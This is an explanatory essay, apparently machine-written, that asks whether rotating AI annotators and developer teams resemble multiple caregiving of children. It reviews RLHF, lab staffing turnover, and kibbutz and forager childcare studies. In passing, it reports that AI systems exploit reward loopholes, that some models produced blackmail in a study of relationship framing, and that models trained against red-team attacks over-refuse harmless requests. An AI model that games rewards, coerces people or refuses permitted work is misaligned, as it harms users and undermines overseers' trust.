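# Whether rotating annotators and developer teams amount to multiple caregiving for AI

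## The comparison and the two things compared

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, and people shape much of how they behave. Annotators are paid to write, score or compare a model's outputs, and developers use their work in training. Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave so that developers can find the failure and correct it through training. A developer team, employed by the company that makes the model, sets the goals of the training and runs it.

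Children, too, often have several caregivers, either at once or one after another. Psychologists have long studied when this goes well or badly. It is an open question whether the two situations are similar enough for findings about children to apply to models.

There is a fair case that rotating annotators and developer teams amount to multiple caregiving. Many people correct a model during its training, new people replace them, and they disagree with each other. One annotator may prefer a blunt answer about a drug's side effects while another prefers one that sends the reader to a doctor, and both preferences go into the training data. This sounds similar to the position of a child whose grandmother allows what her father forbids.

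### How a language model is made

Developers build a model in stages, and people become involved at different points. Pretraining comes first and involves hardly any annotators. The model processes an enormous body of text in small pieces called tokens, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next token a little better. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) describe the result as, in effect, a very powerful auto-complete tool, and hold that the model picks up the great majority of its reasoning patterns at this stage.

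A model fresh from pretraining does not really answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. When asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained version names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain and a deadline in an internet gambling law. A model that has gone through the later stages answers the question and stays on topic.

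Part of that change comes from fine-tuning on examples. Annotators or other models write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those answers just as it learned to predict web pages. It thereby learns to reply to a request instead of continuing it.

Good answers are slow to write, though, and people can often recognise a better answer more easily than they can write or define one. Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on this. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, traces its current form to a 2017 experiment by DeepMind and OpenAI with a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of video clips and picked whichever looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices over about an hour, the robot could do a backflip. OpenAI soon applied the method to text, asking crowd-workers which of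 two summaries or answers they preferred.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides the procedure into four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs. If more than one annotator has ranked the same outputs, the developers then combine the rankings. Next, they use the results to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any output a single score. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

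The same loop also runs with scorers other than human annotators. One is a grader model, an AI model that scores another model's outputs, often against written rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes an early version, in which the model first learned to criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles. Reinforcement learning followed, with an AI system choosing the more harmless answer according to the same principles. For mathematics and programming, developers can use automatic checks, where a program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests. People write the rules and tests but do not look at the individual outputs.

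Red-teamers influence a model through their attacks, which developers turn into training material. Anthropic's collection holds nearly 39,000 attacks, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026). Many such prompts are designed to look innocent, so a model that learns to refuse them may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

The developer team's part is easiest to see in a constitution, a written account of the character and conduct that a model should have. Anthropic's is about 20,000 words long, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its use both in fine-tuning on examples and in reinforcement learning. (Askell works on Claude's character at Anthropic.) The company calls the document "a crucial part of our model training process" in *Claude's new constitution*. One sentence in it can affect every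 output that a grader model scores, whereas an annotator's comparison is one of many, so just counting the people involved would miss this difference in influence.

### The terms from child psychology

Multiple caregiving means that several people regularly care for one child. A girl who spends her mornings at a nursery, her afternoons with a grandmother and her nights with her parents has multiple caregivers, even if the same people look after her for years.

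Caregiver turnover is the replacement of a child's caregivers over time. A boy who lives with one foster mother, then another, then a third has high turnover, even if he never has more than one caregiver at once. Research on children who have several caregivers at once may not apply well to him.

An attachment figure is a particular person whom a child seeks out when distressed and uses as a base for exploring when calm. A toddler who falls over in a playground and runs past three kind strangers to reach her father is treating him as an attachment figure. She seeks him in particular, even though the strangers might comfort her just as skilfully.

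Sensitivity is how promptly and appropriately a caregiver responds to a child's signals. A sensitive caregiver notices a cry, works out whether the child is hungry or tired, and responds soon. Sensitivity differs from indulgence, because the appropriate response to a tired child who wants to stay up is usually to put them to bed.

### Who has drawn the comparison

In 1950, before AI was a field, Alan Turing compared training a machine to bringing up a child. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recounts this comparison and recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which developers start with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions. Shah (2026), in *Raising AI*, also proposes loosening control in stages, from strict rules through negotiation to partnership. He adds that he is borrowing the parents' method, not claiming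 that AI is a child or conscious. Both proposals concern how much freedom to give more capable systems, which is a separate question from what happens when a system has many parents who keep changing.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) compare annotators to caregivers in *Value Internalization*. They simulated simple learners that get rewards from a caregiver and must then manage without one. In their closing discussion, they note that preference training resembles this set-up, with human annotators "acting in a caregiver-like role". In the simulation, the learner fits an internal model to the caregiver's rewards and keeps learning from it after the caregiver has left. Similarly, in preference training, developers fit a reward model to the annotators' ratings, and it keeps scoring responses when no annotator is present. But a reward model is usually a separate program that the finished chatbot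 does not need, whereas the simulated learner's model is part of the learner. The simulated learner also has only one caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner present the comparison as an implication of their work and did not test it on language models.

Aydin and colleagues go further and ask developers to replace "model training" with "model raising". They object that developers now build a model's abilities first and add values afterwards, as a coating that users can strip off with clever prompts. They would rewrite the pretraining text instead, in five ways:

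- Text would reach the model as the experience of a single "I". Before the opening of *Moby Dick*, for instance, the model would read a line in which the narrator says that he is reading *Moby Dick* today.
- Facts would come wrapped in lived situations, such as a kind grandfather explaining forestry and slipping in some lessons about stewardship.
- The "I" would take part in scripted conversations as a pupil, friend or relative, where a model now only reads other people's conversations.
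- The material would run from simple to complex. Definitions of honesty would come early and hard ethical dilemmas late, in place of today's random shuffle.
- The text would carry the chosen values from the first token onward.

Aydin and colleagues report no experiments for this proposal and say they aim to give food for thought. They concede that someone has to choose the values, that customers may prefer a neutral base model they can adapt, and that only an existing language model could rewrite so much text.

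In the proposal, the grandfather is a character in a script, and the older model that writes the scripts is the closest thing to a parent. Aydin and colleagues worry about the many people who wrote the pretraining text, who leave the model with a "mixture of personas". If they are right that pretraining shapes the model most deeply, annotators arrive late and have less influence than a child's caregivers do, which would weaken the comparison with multiple caregiving.

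Hryszko borrows directly from attachment research, where disorganised attachment describes a child who alternates between approach and wariness because a caregiver is a source of both comfort and fear. Preference training rewards a model for pleasing the user and red-teaming rewards it for suspecting the user, and Hryszko argues that the two together produce a similar pattern. He claims only that models' behaviour has the same structure, not that they have biological attachment systems. In 3,000 trials with four models, he changed how the opening instructions framed the model's relationship with people, and coercive outputs such as blackmail fell from 41.5% to 19.0% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one model that produced enough of them to measure. The effect is sizeable, but it comes from changing what a finished model reads, so it can't show that training caused the conflict. The argument also assumes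 that the model treats everyone as one figure, "the user", which is nearly the opposite of having several caregivers.

Psychologists of caregiving make a broader claim, that care is a kind of intelligence in its own right. Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, starts from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system's goals agree with human ones. Programmers can give a machine a goal, but people are often poor at knowing what they want, and a truly intelligent agent would have to revise its goals as the world changes. Parents already face this problem. They pass on the values of earlier generations while protecting a space for children to try out new ones, and Gopnik thinks this skill has been studied far too little. She also states that human children have always had many carers, including aunts, older siblings, grandparents and people outside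 the family.

Gopnik is writing mainly about autonomous agents that may exist one day, so this does not clearly support the comparison. In remarks that the John Templeton Foundation reports, she says the familiar story of a super-intelligent agent is not what "the current systems are doing". Her account of care also sets a standard that annotation may not meet. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in their *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on caregiving, describe care as asymmetrical and altruistic, because the carer has resources that the other person lacks and gives them. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) describes a good caregiver as one who supports the other's developing agency and does not aim at a predetermined outcome. Preference training does aim at an outcome, which is text that people rate highly.

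Gopnik counts baby-sitters and preschool teachers as caregivers even though they work for wages and follow other people's rules, which weakens that objection. A more telling difference is the role of rewards. Christian, who writes mostly about machines caring for people, recounts that the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, and she then dumped them back on the floor so she could sweep them up again for more praise. AI systems exploit loopholes in their rewards in the same way. Christian points out that parents use such rewards as a short-term tactic in the service of wider aims. In preference training, however, the model receives only the score from the annotator.

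### Four questions

Multiple caregiving brings several claims together, and a model's training could fit some of them without fitting the rest. The evidence can speak to each of these separately:

- Are there many people?
- Do they turn over?
- Is their feedback inconsistent?
- Does the learner tell them apart and bond with any of them?

Employment and training records help show how many people were involved, though the answer depends on who is counted. A company may hire many annotators and still get most of its scores from a grader model. Establishing turnover also requires comparing staffing dates with training dates. If an annotator quits after one model is finished and before work on the next begins, there was no turnover during the training of either model.

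Inconsistent feedback can come from two annotators with different standards, or from one annotator whose judgments vary from day to day. A child experiences these two kinds of inconsistency very differently. She can learn that her grandmother is lenient and her father is strict, and behave accordingly with each, but only because she knows which of them is in the room. A learner whose scores don't identify the annotator can't sort them this way.

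To bond, a learner must not only tell people apart but also prefer a particular person and turn to that person under stress, as the toddler in the playground does. Children in studies of losing an attachment figure had already formed such a bond, so if models form none, those studies do not apply to them, however many annotators come and go. Studies of unpredictable care are harder to rule out, because part of the harm might come from the unpredictability itself, which could in principle affect a learner that has never bonded with anyone.

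## Who trains a model, and how long they stay

Developers' papers, news reports and surveys of workers partly answer the first two questions, whether many people train a model and whether the group changes over time. The most detailed records date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described the people they had hired to judge outputs. For 2025 and 2026, much of the evidence comes from people who had just lost their jobs.

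### Annotators in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the training-data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Those who did well received training, detailed written instructions for each task and access to a chat room where researchers answered their questions. The contractors wrote sample answers and, for each of about 33,000 prompts, ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst. If they shared the ranking evenly, each person handled about 800 prompts.

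These annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two outputs. Turnover probably isn't the main reason for their disagreement, since a small group of colleagues can disagree about as much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which the researchers judged summaries themselves. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons.

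OpenAI also tested whether new annotators would judge the model differently. It hired a second group from the same suppliers, skipped the screening test and kept their judgments out of the training. These annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened team, and liked InstructGPT about as much. In another test, the researchers split the original annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four groups at a time and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, less than three percentage points below the 72.4% for annotators whose judgments had gone into the reward model. The unfamiliar annotators came from the same pool as the others, though, so the result may not hold when a company replaces generalists with accountants and doctors.

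Anthropic was less strict about whom it hired and what it told them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that they invited American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and that roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers selected the workers who had the most varied and sophisticated conversations with the model and kept working with them throughout the project. They mostly let these workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* interprets this as a deliberate choice to treat annotators as a source of evidence, which meant they did not need to apply Anthropic's own standards.

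Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The pool of workers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues suspect its quality improved.

The models changed faster than the workers did. For about five weeks, Anthropic gave its workers a newly trained model roughly once a week, and some workers stayed through several versions. Caregiver turnover, by contrast, assumes one child who stays while the adults come and go.

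### Annotators in 2025 and 2026

The workforce has grown greatly since then. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 of them work through its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That number covers work for several developers, so it isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 40 contractors. Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, cites a count by the Dutch research centre SOMO of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 of these companies between them.

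Developers can therefore have little direct contact with the people whose judgments they use. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes Anthropic's statement that several outside platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects. Anthropic made the statement about Claude 3 in 2024 and a similar one about Claude 4 in 2025. Both give less detail than its 2022 paper.

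Some projects still carefully select and train a small pool of annotators. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish models whose makers chose their outside annotators from 70 applicants and drew about 40% of the whole team from their own staff. Everyone started with a trial phase, and only those who agreed closely enough with expert judgments moved on to real annotation. Only specially trained annotators from NASK, one of the institutes behind the project, handled prompts on controversial or toxic subjects.

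Commercial annotators often work under looser arrangements. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of the workers also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey. Still, the lack of training matters for the comparison with caregiving, because someone who judges unfamiliar material in a hurry is likely to be inconsistent even if she stays in the job.

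An annotator may work on a model for a few days or for more than a year. Katya, a writer given a pseudonym in an account on 凤凰网, joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer good. Mercor suspended the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her managers referred only to "the client", so she never learned whose model she was helping to train. Andrew Lauzon worked on Google's Gemini for about 17 months. He joined the contractor GlobalLogic in March 2024, and his contract was ended by email in August 2025, The Free Press Journal reports.

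More than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products lost their jobs that month, and larger cuts followed at other companies. In September 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off about 500 of its 1,500 annotators, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* adds that the company was hiring specialists while laying off generalists. In April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract, according to Arends.

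Such figures are only a rough guide to turnover, because people sometimes keep working after their project ends. In November 2025 Mercor closed a Meta project called Musen, which had employed some 5,000 people at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor then offered the workers new contracts on a very similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor told Business Insider, for *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, that the information was inaccurate, but did not say which parts.

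Contract lengths can mislead in the same way. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports a survey of 81 workers, most of them in Kenya. Of the 63 who gave the length of their contracts, 15 had contracts of under three months, and 14 of those 15 had worked for Sama. But 18 of the 20 people whose contracts had been renewed at least three times had also worked for Sama. Some may well have stayed for a year on a series of short contracts. The survey is also only partly about annotators, since 78 of the 81 workers were content moderators, who mainly police social media posts, and just 21 did any data labelling.

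### Red-teamers

A red-teamer's contact with a model can be very brief. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 324 American crowdworkers who produced the nearly 39,000 attacks that Hryszko cites. The workers tried to get harmful text out of a model in conversations that usually lasted one to four exchanges. At every turn, they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could finish at least two tasks an hour.

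About 50 people carried out about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, or at most about 62 hours of work at the stated pace. Anthropic assigned workers at random to twelve versions of the model, in three sizes and four kinds, without telling them which they had, so even this small group did not get to know any one model. The researchers used about 17,700 of the attacks, all on one version, to train reward models to score less harmful replies higher.

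No ordinary caregiver does adversarial testing. The nearest equivalent might be a stranger who provokes a child for six minutes and passes notes to someone else, who corrects the child later. Anthropic's statements about Claude 3 and Claude 4 list adversarial testing among the tasks of its outside data workers, so people were still doing this work in 2025. It is much harder to establish how many there were and how long they stayed than it is for 2022.

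### Developer teams

Far fewer people set a model's aims. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which shaped how its models interact with people, had roughly 14 researchers in August 2025, when the company moved it into a larger group called Post Training. The team's founding leader, Joanne Jang, left it to start another project at OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* (2025). More changes followed over the next year:

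- Andrea Vallone, who led work on how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis, arranged to leave at the end of 2025. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that her team would answer to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, until the company found a successor.
- In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". He resigned in July, Gizmodo reports.
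- News of Heidecke's own departure came days later, after two years in the post. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the reorganisation around it, which put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems.
- The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes.

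Unless OpenAI filled Vallone's post in the meantime, her team had its third boss in about eight months. That is rapid turnover among leaders, but it is little evidence of turnover among the people doing the daily work. Moving 14 researchers into another department doesn't replace any of them. The new leaders also brought some continuity, since Glaese already headed alignment and Jain had led safety teams before. Heidecke had been at the company since 2021, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

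An older figure suggests heavier losses among the staff as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and many of those people may have had little to do with how ChatGPT behaved at the time.

News coverage also exaggerates turnover, because people who stay in their jobs don't make news. Amanda Askell is an author of the InstructGPT paper, though she had left OpenAI for Anthropic by the time it appeared. She is also an author of Anthropic's two 2022 papers on preference training and red-teaming, and she was still working on Claude's character in 2026. So Claude's developer team has had at least one long-serving member, regardless of annotator turnover.

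People who leave also pass on work that their successors use. The InstructGPT team started from the saved weights of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained for an earlier project. Written instructions let a new annotator apply a predecessor's standard. Developers can also train new models on the judgments of annotators who have left, whereas a nanny who leaves can no longer correct the child. Anthropic collected its 2022 comparisons in three batches and trained its final models on all of them, so a worker who quit after the first batch still influenced those models.

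A constitution can last even longer, because a grader model can keep applying it after the people who wrote it have left, though their successors can also rewrite it. Experiments, rather than staffing records, are needed to determine whether later training overturns the character that earlier training produced.

### How much of the judging people still do

Even in 2022, people did less of the scoring than the phrase "human feedback" suggests. In the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, the model answered about 31,000 prompts for which OpenAI had collected no human judgments, and the reward model scored every answer. The contractors influenced this stage through their earlier work. OpenAI had used their comparisons to train the reward model and their sample answers to train the version of the model that this stage started from, and a penalty helped keep the model close to that version.

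According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had an AI system compare outputs for harmlessness using an early list of principles, but human annotators still compared them for helpfulness. The company was still using human comparisons in 2025, since its statements about Claude 3 and Claude 4 both list choosing preferred outputs among its data workers' tasks.

There have since been signs of further replacement. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* reports that WIRED saw internal documents suggesting GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to automate the rating. This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't establish that the effort succeeded.

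What annotators do is also changing, as Katya's work on the cancelled project suggests. Unlike computer code, advertisements and financial analyses have no automatic test of quality. According to the account on 凤凰网, AI companies are paying billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria that can serve as one. A copywriter who once chose between two advertisements might now spend several hours writing down what makes an advertisement good. A grader model can then apply her list to thousands of outputs that she never sees.

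Neither Anthropic's statements nor the reporting on Mercor gives the share of training scores that come directly from people, so any percentage for a model of late 2026 would be a guess. Most likely, automated scorers do most of the scoring during training, while people supply many of the standards behind it through comparisons, criteria and constitutions. If so, most of the "care" still starts with people, but very little of it reaches the model directly. Losing an annotator would then matter less than if she scored each output herself, and a change to the constitution or the criteria would matter more.

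The table sets out what is known about each group.

| Group | Number of people | Length of stay | Contact with the model | What outlasts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, 2022 | About 40 at OpenAI; at Anthropic, roughly 20 produced about 80% of the data | Anthropic kept a select group throughout, but the wider pool changed | Compared outputs; at OpenAI, also wrote sample answers | Comparisons, sample answers, reward models |
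| Annotators, 2025–26 | 1,500 at xAI before the cuts; about 30,000 a week through Mercor, for several clients | Two days for Katya, about 17 months for Lauzon | Compare or rate outputs, or write criteria, sometimes without knowing whose model it is | Comparisons, criteria, and grader models that use them |
| Red-teamers, 2022 | 324, of whom about 50 made some 80% of the attacks | At most about 62 hours of work each, on average, for the busiest 50 | Short conversations with randomly assigned versions | Nearly 39,000 recorded attacks, reward models |
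| Developer teams | Roughly 14 in OpenAI's Model Behavior team in 2025 | Heidecke spent two years in his post and about five at OpenAI | Set the aims, choose the data and run the training | Instructions, datasets, saved weights, constitutions |

### The missing link to the model's behaviour

None of these records can show that turnover changed a model. To find out whether xAI's dismissals affected Grok, a researcher would need to know which judgments the 500 people had made and which training runs used those judgments. She would also need a version of Grok trained without the change of staff. Comparing Grok before and after September 2025 wouldn't be enough, because xAI was also switching from generalists to specialists.

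Even the first of these requirements is hard to meet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the preference data open to researchers usually include the prompt, the outputs and the choice, and often the time, but not always a reliable code for the annotator. The data usually omit the annotator's workload, breaks and what they had been reading beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that annotators under the same strain may start to favour the same sorts of answer, a bias that collecting more judgments would not remove. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

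The missing codes also mean that replacing annotators can affect a model only if the new annotators choose differently. Suppose one person makes 10,000 comparisons over a year, and a hundred strangers make exactly the same choices in a week. If the data carry no names and the developers train one model on each set, in the same order and with the same settings, the two models will be the same.

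## Field studies of children with many caregivers

A child usually recognises the person looking after her, so a change of caregiver can affect her even if the new one provides the same care. Researchers who study multiple caregiving therefore record who holds, feeds and comforts a child as well as how much care she gets. Infants with a dozen caregivers seem to do well in some of the places they have studied, but in others many of the children were insecure or had no attachment figure.

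### Forager camps

The Efe live in the Ituri forest of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in camps of six to fifty people. Other women usually breastfeed a newborn until the mother's own milk comes in, and they continue to share its care afterwards. Konner (2016), in *Hunter-Gatherer Infancy and Childhood in the Context of Human Evolution*, reports that between 5 and 24 people looked after each Efe infant, with an average of 14.2. People other than the mother accounted for 39% of the infants' physical contact at three weeks and 60% at eighteen weeks. The share of time that three-week-old infants spent with people other than their mother varied by family, from none to about 65%.

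In *The Efe Forager Infant and Toddler's Pattern of Social Relationships*, Tronick, Morelli and Ivey (1992) report that Efe children, observed at five ages between five months and three years, had several relationships at once from the start. Psychologists had commonly assumed instead that an infant bonds with one person first, usually the mother, and adds other relationships later. Tronick et al. argue that a child who grows up with several relationships develops a sense of self that includes other people. However, they observed only social contact, and an infant who spends all morning with an aunt may still want his mother when he is hurt.

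Work on the Aka, foragers of the Central African Republic and the Republic of the Congo, comes closer to measuring attachment. According to Konner's summary, Aka mothers in camp held infants aged one to four months less than 40% of the time. The infants had seven caregivers on an average day and were passed between caregivers 7.3 times an hour. Outside the camp, mothers did nearly 90% of the holding.

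Aka infants directed attachment behaviours (actions to get or stay close to someone) towards five or six people on average. But mothers received almost 75% of these behaviours when the infants were 6.5 to 11 months old, and more than 60% after that. The infants seldom fussed when their mother left them with someone else, and they fussed less with the more sensitive helpers. About 80% of these separations lasted under ten minutes, so the Aka findings are mostly about short absences.

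In *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024) mapped the whole network around each child among the BaYaka, a group of peoples that includes the Aka. They gave everyone in three camps in the Republic of the Congo small radio devices that recorded, every two minutes for several days, who was within three metres of whom. The 19 children under four had about 42 potential helpers each, counting everyone in camp over four. Unrelated campmates, siblings and other young people were near the children most.

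That figure of 42 can't be compared with the Efe average of 14.2. A device can show that a neighbour was close enough to pick up a crying child, but not whether she did. Chaudhary and colleagues also measured each helper's share of the total time helpers spent near the child, which excludes the mother's time.

The stability of these networks is harder to establish. BaYaka families often move between camps, so a child's neighbours may change a lot over a year, and recordings of less than ten days can't show how much. Some relatives probably provide continuity, since eleven of the children lived in the same camp as their mother's mother.

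Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, compared the !Xun of Namibia, whom anthropologists have described as mother-centred, with the Baka of Cameroon, whom they have described as cooperative. The researchers observed all the children under five in one village of each people, 17 !Xun and 23 Baka, for 504 hours in total. Every 30 seconds they noted whether someone was holding or breastfeeding the child.

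Mothers in the two villages held their children under 30 months about equally often, in 27% of the intervals among the !Xun and 28% among the Baka. Other people held the child in 15% of the intervals among the !Xun and 24% among the Baka. Mothers therefore did roughly 64% of all holding among the !Xun and 54% among the Baka, if one ignores intervals in which the child passed from one person to another. The extra holding that Baka children received from others seems to have added to their mothers' holding rather than replaced it.

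With only 40 children, Tanaka and colleagues could have missed a modest difference between the mothers. They also had to compare !Xun records from 2004 with Baka records from 2023, and they left out overnight forest camps, where care may differ. They did not count each child's caregivers, measure attachment or track how long any helper stayed.

Helpers may also benefit a child indirectly. Among the !Kung, another people of southern Africa, mothers accounted for 75–80% of infants' physical contact, and other people responded to about half of the bouts of crying, often together with the mother. Kruger and Konner (2010), in *Who responds to crying*, relay the idea that having other people around made it easier for mothers to stay sensitive. !Kung infants started crying as often as Dutch infants did but cried for about half as long in total. Konner links the shorter crying to physical contact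 and quick responses, neither of which requires many caregivers.

The forager studies show that multiple caregiving is an ordinary way to bring up a child. They give less evidence of how the children turn out, because most of them measured holding, contact or closeness. Research on kibbutzim is a better source for standard attachment tests of children with several caregivers.

### Kibbutz children at night

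A kibbutz is an Israeli cooperative community, usually of 400 to 900 people. For much of the twentieth century, children in most kibbutzim slept in a children's house, away from their parents, from infancy. Van IJzendoorn (1994), in *Attachment in context*, traces the custom to the hard early years, when the children slept in the only brick building and the adults lived in tents. The founders also wanted to free women for work and to raise children suited to communal life. In a worldwide sample of 183 societies, no other society had infants sleep away from their parents.

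Each infant had familiar caregivers during the day. At night, two watchwomen looked after all the children under 12 in the kibbutz, making rounds and listening over intercoms. The watchwomen changed every week.

Psychologists measure attachment with a procedure called the Strange Situation. A mother twice leaves her infant for three minutes in an unfamiliar room, and observers watch what the infant does when she returns. A secure infant may be upset but calms down once she is back. An avoidant infant keeps away from her, and an ambivalent one seeks contact while resisting it. Some researchers add disorganised attachment as a fourth category.

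In the early 1980s, researchers found that 59% of 85 communally sleeping kibbutz infants were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 75% of 36 infants in city day care. They suspected that communal sleeping explained the difference. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) tested this by comparing 23 infants who slept communally with 25 kibbutz infants who slept at home. The infants were 14 to 22 months old, each from a different infants' house, and the people who rated the recordings did not know where any infant slept.

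Eleven of the 23 communal sleepers were securely attached (48%), against 20 of the 25 home sleepers (80%). Nearly all the insecure infants were ambivalent, and none was avoidant. When the researchers added the disorganised category, the secure shares fell to 26% and 60%, but the gap remained.

The home sleepers also had several caregivers. Infants in both groups spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, in an infants' house, normally in a group of six with two caregivers. Observers rated the daytime care as equally good, and the groups were also similar in the infants' temperament, illness history and how their mothers played with them. Mothers of home sleepers went away from their infants more often and for longer, but Sagi and colleagues found no sign that this explained the difference in attachment.

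They attribute this to the communal sleepers' inconsistent care. The infants' mothers responded to them all day, but when they cried at night, about ten times a week, someone they hardly knew came. In his own account, Van IJzendoorn says most of the watchwomen were not complete strangers to the children, but he still thinks the weekly rotation made a sensitive response nearly impossible.

Interviews with the mothers about their own childhoods support the same conclusion. A mother who talks about her early relationships in a secure way usually has a secure infant. In van IJzendoorn's account, mother and infant matched in 76% of pairs whose infants slept at home, but only 40% of pairs whose infants slept communally. This would be expected if communal sleeping overrode the mothers' own influence on the relationship.

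Even so, the families weren't randomly assigned to a sleeping arrangement. The communal kibbutzim in the sample all voted to end the practice within two years of the observations, and many had waited mainly because they couldn't afford bigger family homes. Sagi and colleagues take this as evidence that members of these kibbutzim cared no less about children. It also means the two groups may have differed in wealth, or in how content the parents were with the arrangement. With 48 infants in all, a test that finds no difference in temperament, for example, could easily miss a moderate one.

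Sleeping arrangements also leave much unexplained. Disorganised attachment was unusually common in both groups, at 44% of communal sleepers and 32% of home sleepers. Sagi and colleagues mention the hardships of many Israeli families as a possible reason but don't pursue this explanation.

Follow-up work suggests that kibbutz infants had separate relationships with their different caregivers and that more than one of these mattered. According to Van IJzendoorn, researchers saw most of the children from the first kibbutz study again at age five. Those who had been securely attached to their daytime caregiver as infants were more empathic and independent in kindergarten, whereas attachment to their parents did not predict these traits. In another analysis, the best predictor of how the children did later was their combined security with mother, father and caregiver. These are correlations, so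 an easy-going temperament might explain some of them by helping a child both bond with everyone and get on well at school.

### London's residential nurseries

The psychologist Barbara Tizard followed 65 children who lived in residential nurseries in London in the 1960s and had no parent to go back to in the evening. A child there could meet dozens of staff in a few years. According to the Therapeutic Care Journal's review of her book *Adoption*, all the children entered before they were four months old and stayed beyond the age of two.

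Zeanah and colleagues (2005), in *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, summarise what happened to the children next. Between the ages of two and four, 24 were adopted and 15 returned to their birth families. The other 26 stayed in the nurseries. At age four, eight of those 26 were withdrawn and unresponsive and showed no sign of being attached to anyone in particular. The other 18 did not fit that description, but they were not necessarily securely attached.

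The withdrawn four-year-olds had no particular attachment to anyone, which is a different problem from the one in the kibbutz. An ambivalent infant who clings to his mother and pushes her away is still attached to her.

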